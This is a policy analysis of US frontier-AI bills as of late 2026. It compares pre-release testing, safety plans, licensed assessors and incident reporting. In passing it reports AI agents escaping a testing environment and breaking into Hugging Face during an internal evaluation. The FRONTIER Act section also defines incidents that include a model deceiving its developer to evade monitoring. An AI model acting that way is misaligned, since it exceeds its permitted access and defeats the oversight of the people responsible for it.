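Critics still see a licensing system in the bill. *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, describes developers submitting their models for "potential nationalization" before they get permission to sell them. It also wrongly claims that the department could nationalize a technology if it judged harm probable enough. Nationalization appears once in the bill, among the options the program would develop in case artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise. Congress would have to pass another law to allow nationalization.

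Coyle (2025), who writes about chemical security legislation, makes a more careful version of the complaint in *Review*. He accepts that the bill gives the department no regulatory power over developers, but argues that compulsory disclosure backed by heavy fines amounts to a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. He adds that nothing in the bill forbids the department from regulating.

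His last point is weak, because a federal agency needs authority from Congress to issue binding rules, and Congress does not grant it by saying nothing. His prediction about growth is more plausible. The plan due after 360 days has to recommend licensing requirements, so the sponsors clearly expect Congress to consider them. But Congress would have to vote on them, and the program would end after seven years if members lost interest.

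S. 2938 does not require developers to get a licence, since no authority has to approve a release, so in that sense it is a disclosure law. But a hostile secretary could still delay a release, because the bill does not limit the number of requests, set a deadline for the tests, or explain what it means to "participate". The department could keep asking for more material and argue that the company was not yet in compliance. With fines of at least $1 million a day, most companies would wait rather than go to court.

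The objection is wrong about the main design of S. 2938 but right that the bill has a flaw. Romney's bill contained a true veto, but its deadlines and appeals made it more predictable for companies. A short amendment could fix S. 2938, for example by treating a developer as compliant a fixed period after it supplies the materials. The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and Lawler introduced in the House on 10 November 2026, works somewhat like this. Developers would give the National Security Agency access to a covered model for 30 days, which the government could extend by another 30, and would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, they could release the model.

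### Other arguments against testing first

Some objections apply to any system of testing before release, however carefully Congress drafts it.

The first objection concerns speed. Johnson has warned Congress not to "smother American innovation", and Reason argues that developers would have less incentive to advance if the government could step in whenever a product became too good. A 90-day review is a serious delay in an industry whose leading companies replace their best models several times a year. Romney's bill would have limited the delay by letting the office skip reviews, and a 30-day period like Gottheimer's would cause even less delay. The speed argument is strongest against S. 2938, which sets no time limit.

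Testing can also miss problems. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in Biometric Update, has warned that "pre-deployment testing is important, but it is not enough". After release, millions of people use a model in ways that no tester thought of, and other companies connect it to tools and data that the tests did not include. Ho wants harms to be reported after release as well, so that the government can respond. This is a reason to add a reporting duty to S. 2938 but a weak reason to drop the tests, which would still catch the dangers that experts know how to look for.

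Supporters of the bill worry more about what happens before release. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from MIRI, a research group that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, calls the bill "a great first step" but notes with regret that it does not require disclosure before training begins or before a company uses a model internally. The bill is slightly stronger than MIRI suggests. Anyone who takes steps to start a training run for a commercial system already counts as a developer, so the department could ask for information at that stage. But developers would not have to announce training runs, so the department might not know when to ask. The ban also covers only access outside the company, so an unreleased model could still do harm during internal use or testing, as happened at Hugging Face.

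If the program used all its powers, the Energy Department would hold the weights of every leading American model, and a thief could steal them all by breaking into one place. The department has long experience of guarding nuclear secrets, but the bill sets no security standard for the material the department collects and no limit on sharing it. Coyle fears that the department could pass the information on, or have to release it under the Freedom of Information Act. Public release is the smaller worry, because that act already exempts trade secrets and classified information. Romney's bill would have required the new office to set up procedures for protecting companies' sensitive information.

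### The two bills side by side

| | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616) | AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | New office in the Commerce Department | New program in the Energy Department |
| Risks | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, cyber | Also loss of control, scheming, civil liberties, competition, jobs |
| Who runs the test | Developer, using the government's test | Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible |
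| After a bad result | Commerce may prohibit release | Report to the developer |
| Time limit on review | 90 days | None |
| Appeal | Second review, or commerce secretary | None |
| Daily fine | Up to $1 million | At least $1 million |
| Prison | Up to ten years | None |
| Money | $50 million authorized | None |
| Start | Test and rules due after a year | Program due after 90 days |
| Status | Lapsed 3 January 2025 | In committee; lapses 3 January 2027 |

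Romney's bill would have taken effect more slowly than S. 2938 but would have done more. Congress could pass S. 2938 sooner after an incident, partly because it requires less, and the first tests could begin within months. Passing it might be enough for a Congress under pressure to claim that it had acted, but the government would still have no power to stop the next dangerous model.

Neither bill has got beyond its first committee. The Senate referred S. 2938 to the Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, and Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, still showed that referral as the latest action in June 2026. It counted one of the committee's 28 members as a cosponsor. She is Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who chairs a subcommittee and joined the bill in March 2026. *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), a post on Coyle's blog Chemical Facility Security News, suggested that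 she might have enough influence to get the bill considered, but that opposition from the AI industry could stop it.

ARI supported S. 2938, as it had supported Romney's bill. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called S. 2938 "a welcome show of bipartisan support", according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. But two Republicans and one Democrat are few supporters for a bill that needs 60 votes. If Hawley and Blumenthal reintroduce it in January and Cantwell chairs the committee, it may have to compete with her own, stricter framework.

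## Published safety plans, outside audits and incident reports

Under some bills, developers would decide whether to release a model, but they would have to write down how they deal with the worst risks, let outsiders check their work, and tell the government quickly when something goes wrong. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, is the most developed bill of this kind. On 19 November, Trahan proposed revisions to it, and three other House members published an outline for a similar bill.

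### The case for disclosure over approval

A government that tests every model before release needs tests that predict harm and enough staff to run them without holding up the industry. Developers already have the engineers, the test results and the models. A law on safety plans would make each developer decide in advance which capabilities are dangerous, how it will look for them and what it will do if it finds them, and releases would not have to wait for an official's decision. A company that breaks a voluntary plan risks some embarrassment, but breaking a plan that the law requires could bring a daily fine.

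Safety plans and audits also cover work that a release test misses, such as the internal evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Several of the FRONTIER Act's duties apply to internal use as well as release.

The government would learn from incident reports what goes wrong in practice. An agency that received reports from every developer could notice the same failure at several of them, which no single company could do. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of the bill's first sponsors, called that week's escape from a testing environment "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

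Large developers already do some of this. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes a state requirement to publish a company-wide plan for risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, nearly the same threshold as in the federal bill. California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's will follow in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*. A federal law of this type would therefore disrupt companies less than a new testing program would.

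The bill might also be easier to pass. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, told the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that it covers only "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called it imperfect but said Congress needed a bill that could become law. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees some signs that mandatory incident reporting could win veto-proof majorities, though he is less sure of this than of support for protecting model weights from theft.

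Disclosure achieves little unless someone acts on it. A company can publish a poor safety plan, and an agency can leave an incident report unread even if it was filed on time. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for the plans and license the assessors of the biggest companies, and by letting the commerce secretary suspend a model in an emergency.

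### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

The bill text published by Trahan's office applies to general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer, so a company could not stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. The bill sorts developers into three tiers by revenue and AI spending, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

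| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone that has trained a frontier model or begun to | Public report on each new model; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Safety plan, yearly audit, registration, regular reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by an IVO |

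The amounts cover the previous 36 months, include those of affiliated companies, and are recalculated on the first day of each month. AI spending includes security and evaluation as well as development and training.

A developer has to pass both the spending test and the revenue test to move up a tier. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion on AI but sold almost nothing would stay in the bottom tier, with no duty to write a safety plan or hire an auditor. This is odd, because a company with investors' money and no customers could still train a very dangerous model.

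The plans and assessments cover only catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have done one of three things: given help that the public could not get elsewhere with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft; or evaded the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

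### Safety plans and the yearly audit

Every frontier developer, whatever its size, would have to publish a report before or when it releases a new or substantially changed model. The report would describe the model's intended uses and restrictions, and any assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. Developers could not knowingly make false statements in it.

A large frontier developer would also have to write, publish and follow a safety plan, which the bill calls a frontier AI framework. The plan would be due a year after enactment, or 90 days after the developer reaches the tier if that is later. It would have to explain:

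- the thresholds at which the developer treats a capability as a possible catastrophic risk;
- how it decides whether to release a model and whether to use it internally;
- how it uses outside testers;
- how it protects model weights from theft;
- how it responds to critical safety incidents;
- who inside the company makes sure that staff follow the plan.

The company would choose its own thresholds, but a new under secretary of commerce would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for the plans and would review them every year. If the company made a material change to its plan, it would have 30 days to publish a justification. It could redact trade secrets and security details from published documents, but it would have to explain the redactions and send the under secretary a full copy.

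Once a year the company would hire a third party to audit its compliance. The auditor would report whether the company had "substantially complied" with its own plan, describe any material departures and assess its internal controls. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The company would publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

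The audit checks whether a company follows its own safety plan. An auditor could honestly give a good report to a company that had carefully followed a weak plan, as long as the plan met the under secretary's minimum. Under the bill, IVOs judge the plan itself, and only the very large developers are required to have that review.

### What a licensed assessor would judge

An independent verification organization (IVO) would be a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. To get a license, it would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. A very large frontier developer would hire an IVO to judge continuously whether the developer's plan, monitoring and safeguards are good enough. The developer would have to give the IVO timely access to staff, systems and unredacted records on request.

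The IVO would assess whether the developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as safeguards adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. At least every six months, it would report to the company and the under secretary at the same time and recommend any corrections. If it learned that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to send a further report. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

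If the IVO decided that a model's safeguards fell short in a way that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the commerce secretary as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours. The IVO could not stop the model on its own, but the secretary would then consider an emergency order.

### A developer that moves up a tier

Suppose a company that has trained a frontier model earns $400 million in 2026, $1.2 billion in 2027 and $3 billion in 2028, and spends $13 billion on AI over the three years. On 1 January 2029, its revenue for the previous 36 months is $4.6 billion. It has spent enough for the top tier but has not earned enough, so it remains a large frontier developer. By then it is publishing a safety plan, hiring an auditor every year and filing a disclosure statement that names its main owners.

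In January 2029, the company earns $450 million. January 2026, when it earned $30 million, drops out of the 36-month window, and the total rises to $5.02 billion. On 1 February the company becomes a very large frontier developer. It has 90 days, until 2 May, to hire an IVO if the Commerce Department licensed the first available IVO by May 2028. If the first license came later, the deadline would also be later.

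The first assessment report would be due by early November. If it finds that the company's safeguards against cyberattacks are inadequate and recommends tighter ones, the company has 14 days to tell the IVO in writing what it will do. The IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and send the under secretary its own summary, along with the IVO's opinion. Missing one of these deadlines could cost the company up to $1 million a day. Rejecting the recommendation would not by itself break the law, although the under secretary would know about it.

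### Critical safety incidents

The duty to report incidents applies to developers in all three tiers. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of the model;
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

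Deception does not have to be reported if it happens in a test designed to provoke it, so researchers can look for the behavior without filing a report each time. The bill does not define loss of control, so the under secretary or a court would have to decide whether, for example, an agent that briefly left its test environment had escaped control.

A developer would have to report an incident to the under secretary within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it had happened. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours of discovering it. Members of the public could report through the same confidential channel, but the under secretary would have to review only the developers' reports.

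Large frontier developers would also send a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. This is one of the bill's more useful parts, because outsiders otherwise know very little about unreleased models.

Starting in January 2028, Congress would receive a yearly summary of incidents, with the details anonymized and combined. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the incident reports themselves, so they might learn more than members of Congress.

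### Who could go to court

The US attorney general could sue a developer for fines of up to $1 million per violation per day and ask a court to order compliance. A state attorney general who had opted in could do the same after notifying the federal government, but a federal suit would block any new state suit against the same developer over the same violation and suspend one already under way.

The bill gives victims of an AI disaster no right to sue the developer for breaking its rules. They could sue an IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, but only for death or serious physical injury, and only if they proved willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had followed the bill's rules and the under secretary's regulations could not be guilty of willful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms would assess models, because one mistake could bankrupt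 them. But immunity this broad also removes a good reason to be careful, and leaves the threat of losing the license as the main deterrent.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan released in early June 2026. The draft also covered subjects as varied as liquid cooling and the use of AI to impersonate federal officials. Its sponsors introduced the part on frontier oversight as a separate bill seven weeks later, which the blog post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls fast "for Congress on anything".

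The shorter bill left out the titles on the workforce, cybersecurity and research, and the provisions on fraud and free speech. It kept the frontier rules, which had always been the most important part for AI developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It is also easier to move through Congress because fewer committees have jurisdiction over it.

Two of the omissions weaken the FRONTIER Act. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would have written CAISI into law with language from the Future of AI Innovation Act. It would also have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, which was receiving $15 million, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). The FRONTIER Act authorizes no such sum for the new under secretary's office.

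The draft also protected whistleblowers from retaliation. Under the FRONTIER Act, an employee who knew that a company had hidden an incident could report it as a member of the public, but nothing in the bill would stop the company from firing them. This gap matters because the reporting system depends on companies to disclose their own failures. If Wiblin is right that whistleblower protections might command very large majorities, restoring the section could even help the bill pass.

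The sponsors also rewrote the definitions within two months. In June the tiers depended only on the previous year's revenue, with thresholds of $50 million and $500 million, so a company below $50 million fell outside the rules however large its model. The July bill covers every developer above the compute threshold and puts the heavier duties only on those that spend heavily. It also adds cyber weapons to the list of catastrophic risks. In June a licensed IVO would both audit compliance and judge whether a plan was adequate, but the July bill separates the two jobs. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that disagreements over definitions and scope look small but have often held up legislation.

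Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, who praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed its limits on state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but harmful on balance for the same reason. The July bill has a narrower clause on state law and adds the emergency power, which does not appear in the draft's table of contents.

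### Assessors whom the developer pays

A developer would choose its own IVO. An assessor that hopes to keep a client has a reason to avoid reporting bad news, and so few developers reach the top tier that losing one might put an assessor out of business.

The bill's main protection is the IVO's license, which the under secretary would have to revoke if the IVO lost its independence, departed seriously from its approved methods or vouched for models that turned out not to meet the standard. An IVO could keep its license after such a failure if it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and the failure happened because the developer refused to make it. An assessor with doubts would therefore be safer putting them in writing. The under secretary would also receive each report at the same time as the company, which would make it harder for the IVO and the company to negotiate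 the final wording.

These are good incentives, but the bill has two gaps. It bans fees that depend on the result for the yearly auditor, but the ban does not mention IVOs, whose conflict-of-interest rules the under secretary would write later. The bill also does not limit how often a developer may change its IVO, so a company could drop a strict one. Congress could deal with both problems by having the under secretary assign IVOs and pay them from a fee on developers. The bill already charges large developers a registration fee.

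### Whether there would be any assessors

ARI argues in its paper on frontier governance that no private market for this kind of checking exists yet, so the government has to do the work at first and could hand it over gradually as approved firms appear. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a very large developer would not need an IVO until a year after the Commerce Department licensed the first one able to take on work, so the requirement would never take effect if no organization qualified.

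In the meantime the yearly audits would go ahead, but nobody outside the government would be responsible for judging whether the largest companies' plans were good enough. The under secretary's minimum requirements would help a little, but it would be better to let CAISI or another agency do the assessments until the first IVO is ready.

California may help create a market for outside AI audits. It has passed one law to set up a system of independent verification organizations and another to register AI auditors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Firms that start doing this work there could also apply for a federal license.

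California's experience also raises doubts about letting companies write their own plans. On 18 November, less than a year after the state's own law on safety plans took effect, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that the state, not the companies, should set the baseline standards. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements would partly address these doubts, but how strict they are would depend on an official appointed by the commerce secretary.

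### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The standard for IVOs is the most questionable part of the bill. Safeguards are acceptable if the expected benefits of a model outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected loss is $10 million a year, which the benefits of any popular model would exceed. An IVO could read the standard to mean that such a model needs no further safeguards, even if better ones were cheap. The people at risk may also not be the people who benefit from the model.

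Supporters can reply that a standard of zero risk would rule out every powerful model, and that regulators of medicines also weigh benefits against harms. The rule accounts for size as well as probability, so very large disasters count heavily even when they are unlikely. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people means 100 expected deaths. But nobody can measure such a probability. If the IVO put it at one in a million, the expected toll would fall to one death and the model might pass.

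The standard would work better if it also set a limit on risk that no benefit could justify exceeding and required companies to adopt safeguards that cost little compared with the harm they prevent. The under secretary might be able to add similar rules through the minimum requirements for assessments. But a regulation cannot override the definition in the statute, and a company could challenge one that seemed to.

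### How few developers the main duties reach

Franklin presents the bill's narrow reach as a strength because it would spare startups the paperwork. It would be a weakness if a smaller company built something dangerous. The duty to report incidents partly addresses this, since it applies regardless of revenue or spending. A small developer above the compute threshold would have to report stolen weights, though it would not need a plan to prevent the theft.

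As in the AI Risk Evaluation Act, the compute threshold here could miss efficiently trained models. The under secretary would review all the thresholds at least every two years, taking advances in efficiency into account, but could only raise them, even though more efficient training is an argument for a lower compute threshold. Congress may have wanted to reassure small companies that no future official would bring them under the bill. Letting the under secretary lower the compute threshold while keeping the money tests fixed would also reassure them, without leaving out efficiently trained models.

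### Trahan's revisions of 19 November

Trahan's revisions deal with independent access, corrective orders, near misses and a confirmed official, all points on which the July text is weak.

**Independent access.** Under the July text, the IVO must ask the developer for what it needs, and the developer can impose reasonable, narrow security rules. The IVO must describe any material limits on its access in its report. However, an assessor can only ask for records it knows about, and a company may be slow to volunteer bad news. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that legislation place independent evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access".

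**Corrective orders.** Under the July text, a developer has to answer its IVO's recommendations but does not have to carry them out, and the secretary can step in only when a catastrophic risk is present or impending. A power to order corrections would let the government deal with a serious flaw before it became an emergency. It may be the most valuable of the four changes, and companies will probably resist it most.

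The July list of critical safety incidents leaves out most near misses, meaning failures that could have caused harm but did not. The June draft was broader because it counted any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures. That wording would have produced many trivial reports, which may be why the sponsors removed it. Regulators would still learn a good deal from a narrower rule on near misses, since a failure that causes no harm can have the same cause as one that does.

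Under the July text, the commerce secretary appoints the under secretary without a Senate vote. Requiring Senate confirmation would let senators question the nominee and make the official somewhat harder to replace with a loyalist, but it could also leave the post empty for months after an incident.

The changes would strengthen the law, but they may make the bill lose its Republican lead. Politico's report that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte suggests she knows this. Without him, the Republican votes that any bill needs in the Senate would be harder to find.

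### The SAFE AI Act outline

Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah released their outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act the same day. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency from frontier developers. It would also include civil penalties and a targeted emergency power to stop a dangerous model. Maloy said the bill would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work.

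The outline and the FRONTIER Act largely agree on these points. They differ most clearly over the states, which could adopt stronger protections under the SAFE AI Act. The SAFE AI Act could be a useful fallback if Trahan and Obernolte stop working together, because it already has a Republican sponsor. But it has no statutory text. Beyer said the three were still seeking advice on the wording and working with the committees that would handle it.

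### Committee status

No committee is known to have marked up either proposal. LegiScan still listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee on 9 September 2026. The SAFE AI Act was only an outline on 19 November, so there was no bill to refer to a committee.

If the FRONTIER Act lapses in January, its sponsors could reintroduce the July text the same week, and that text is complete enough for a committee to start work at once. Trahan would first have to choose between offering that version, which Obernolte has already endorsed, and offering her own.

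## Standards and voluntary testing: the bills that cleared committee

Between July 2024 and June 2026, House and Senate committees approved more than two dozen AI bills, often without a vote against. These bills would require much less of developers than the FRONTIER Act would. Those closest to frontier safety would mostly have NIST write guidance and test models whose developers agree to testing. The one clear success is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in 2025 and deals with intimate images published without consent.

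### The case for measuring first

A law that requires AI models to be safe needs a way to test whether they are, and the science of testing them is young. The leading standards and testing bill would have government scientists catalogue the existing tests and check whether they work. If Congress made developers pass today's tests, it might lock in poor ones, and companies would learn to train models to pass them.

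Supporters also want standards that many regulators can use. At a House hearing in January 2026, Obernolte said CAISI's evaluations were essential to "a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. He also called it unhealthy for each administration to create a new agency. The Trump administration had renamed the center and changed its mission in June 2025. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed that Congress should write the center into law, but wanted it to concentrate on standards, which he considers NIST's strength.

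Another argument is that companies will show more to an agency that cannot punish them. Even Warner's mandatory testing bill would keep incident reporting voluntary, as in the aviation industry's safety reporting system (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda*, 2026). The argument is stronger for near misses, which outsiders would otherwise never hear about, than for release decisions, where a company may have billions of dollars at stake.

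Voluntary standards can also become binding later. Government buyers can require them in contracts, courts can use them to judge whether a company was careful, and Congress can make them mandatory once they have worked in practice.

One objection to voluntary testing is that a company with a worrying model has the most reason to avoid the test. Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing cannot substitute for national security oversight, according to MeriTalk, and some in the industry agree. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Amodei responded to Trump's June order on voluntary reviews by proposing mandatory third-party testing.

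A voluntary program also gives companies less certainty than it seems to. In the same month as that order, the administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw public access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, then lifted them by the end of June. A law that keeps CAISI's testing voluntary would not stop officials from using other powers like these.

### What the Future of AI Innovation Act would do

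The current version is S. 3952, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Its central provision would give NIST 90 days to establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center already exists, so NIST could probably meet the deadline easily. Establishing it by statute would prevent a later commerce secretary from closing it without going to Congress.

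The center's mission would be to help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems. The bill lists 17 functions, which include:

- assessing AI systems, using public information or whatever companies choose to provide;
- supporting red-teaming and offering companies independent reviews of their security;
- examining safeguards against cyberattacks and against the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats;
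- writing a toolkit for responding to cybersecurity incidents that involve AI.

The list also covers the detection of AI-generated images and the occupations that need more training, so a small office would have a lot to do besides frontier safety.

NIST would also support technical standards for testing the parts of an AI system, from the data centers to partially trained models. These would be consensus standards, so companies and other experts would have to agree on them. A consortium of companies, researchers and civil society groups would advise the center at least once every three months.

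Within a year, NIST and the Energy Department would create or adapt a program of testbeds (facilities for controlled tests). They would give priority to security weaknesses, including a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks on its own, and could use classified facilities at the national laboratories. Companies that sell foundation models, or AI agents and robots built on them, could volunteer their products for testing. The bill defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data at scale and adaptable to many tasks. It sets no compute threshold, and has little need for one because it imposes no duties on foundation model developers.

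In August 2024, the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models before and after release. The section of S. 3952 that creates the center sets no terms for such agreements. NIST would negotiate with each company, and a company could withdraw from its agreement or hold back a particular model without violating the bill.

The bill gives the NIST director no new enforcement authority, and the testbed program could not require anyone to disclose information. If a test showed that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the center could inform and advise the developer, but could not delay the release or fine the company.

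Under the confidentiality rules, only the company and the center could see material the company had marked confidential, and the center could share only combined, anonymous data with other agencies. Companies would probably hand over more on these terms. But after an incident, the center might hold test results that explained an attack and be unable to give them to Homeland Security without the company's consent. An emergency exception would fix this.

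The rest of the bill covers prize competitions, at least 20 public datasets, a review of federal rules that hinder AI, and a coalition of allies to work on standards, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. China could join the coalition only if it met trade conditions. The testbed program would end after seven years, but the center would be permanent.

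### Two attempts in the Senate

Cantwell, who then chaired the Commerce Committee, introduced the first version, S. 4178, on 18 April 2024. The committee planned to vote on it in May but pulled it from the agenda, according to DLA Piper (2024). It approved an amended text by voice vote on 31 July. The sponsors eventually included four Republicans, four Democrats and an independent. FastDemocracy's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* lists Schumer, then the majority leader, among them.

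S. 4178 still never reached the floor. In August, Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) judged that an election year left too little time for any of the committee's AI bills to pass on their own, and that Schumer probably hoped to attach some to must-pass legislation. The committee did not formally report S. 4178 until 18 December, 140 days after the vote, according to The Lobby News' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*. The bill lapsed when the Congress ended 16 days later.

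Blackburn and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, joined Young and Cantwell in sponsoring the 2026 version. According to the sponsors' release, published by Capitol Releases, the new text reflects Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the institute. Supporters included a software trade association and two groups that want stronger safety rules, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*. The bill went to the Commerce Committee, and there is no record of a vote since.

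Its ideas moved faster in the House. The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 included the center, the testbeds, a review of federal rules and a standards coalition without China, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The sponsors later split up the draft, and the part on CAISI became the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363. The House Science Committee approved it on 25 June, three weeks after the draft came out.

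### The record of markups

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024) lists the 31 July 2024 votes, and the House Science Committee has published those from June 2026. Tech Policy Press's *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* covers the September 2024 House markup. The table shows the bills closest to frontier safety, with the TAKE IT DOWN Act for comparison.

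| Bill | Committee and date | Vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act, S. 4178 | Senate Commerce, 31 July 2024 | Voice vote | Lapsed; reintroduced February 2026 |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, S. 3312 | Senate Commerce, 31 July 2024 | Voice vote | Lapsed |
| VET AI Act, S. 4769 | Senate Commerce, 31 July 2024 | Voice vote | Lapsed |
| CREATE AI Act, S. 2714 | Senate Commerce, 31 July 2024 | 19–7 | Lapsed |
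| TEST AI Act, S. 3162 | Senate Commerce, 31 July 2024 | Voice vote, in a block | Lapsed |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, S. 4569 | Senate Commerce, 31 July 2024 | Voice vote, in a block | Lapsed; new version became law in May 2025 |
| AI Advancement and Reliability Act, H.R. 9497 | House Science, September 2024 | Approved | Lapsed |
| AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363 | House Science, 25 June 2026 | 29–0 | No floor vote by 17 September 2026 |
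| CREATE AI Act, H.R. 2385 | House Science, 25 June 2026 | 29–0 | No floor vote by 17 September 2026 |
| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, H.R. 9333 | House Science, 25 June 2026 | 29–0 | No floor vote by 17 September 2026 |
| READ AI Models Act, H.R. 6461 | House Science, 25 June 2026 | 35–0 | No floor vote by 17 September 2026 |

The AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, written by Thune and Klobuchar, was the most demanding of the testing and standards bills. As introduced, it would have made companies certify that AI systems used in high-stakes settings, such as critical infrastructure, met Commerce Department standards. *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (Office of Sen. John Thune, 2024) describes its aim as a few "basic rules of the road" with limited government intervention. The bill regulated how companies use AI and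 did not single out the most capable models. It is probably the earlier bill that Thune and Klobuchar have been reviving in their 2026 negotiations. If so, Thune, now the Senate majority leader, is working from a text that the Commerce Committee approved in 2024.

The VET AI Act would have directed NIST to write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators of AI systems. Like the FRONTIER Act's provisions on licensed assessors, it dealt with outside evaluation, but it would not have required any company to hire an evaluator. In *Four Bills Advance to Ensure Commonsense AI Governance and Innovation* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, welcomed the VET AI Act, the CREATE AI Act, and Cantwell's and Thune's bills.

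H.R. 9363 is in substance the successor to Obernolte and Lieu's AI Advancement and Reliability Act, and would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Babin, the committee's chair, says that collaboration with industry under the bill is voluntary and that the bill bars the center from regulating, making rules or enforcing them (House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*). The committee accepted amendments directing the center to work on standards for AI agents and to track trends in AI systems that do AI research. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an incident relevant to the amendments' work on agents, though the committee had asked only for standards.

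The committee's other new bills are just as mild. The AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act would have NIST run a voluntary program to collect reports of AI flaws, and the READ AI Models Act would have NIST write templates for documenting models.

### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act had

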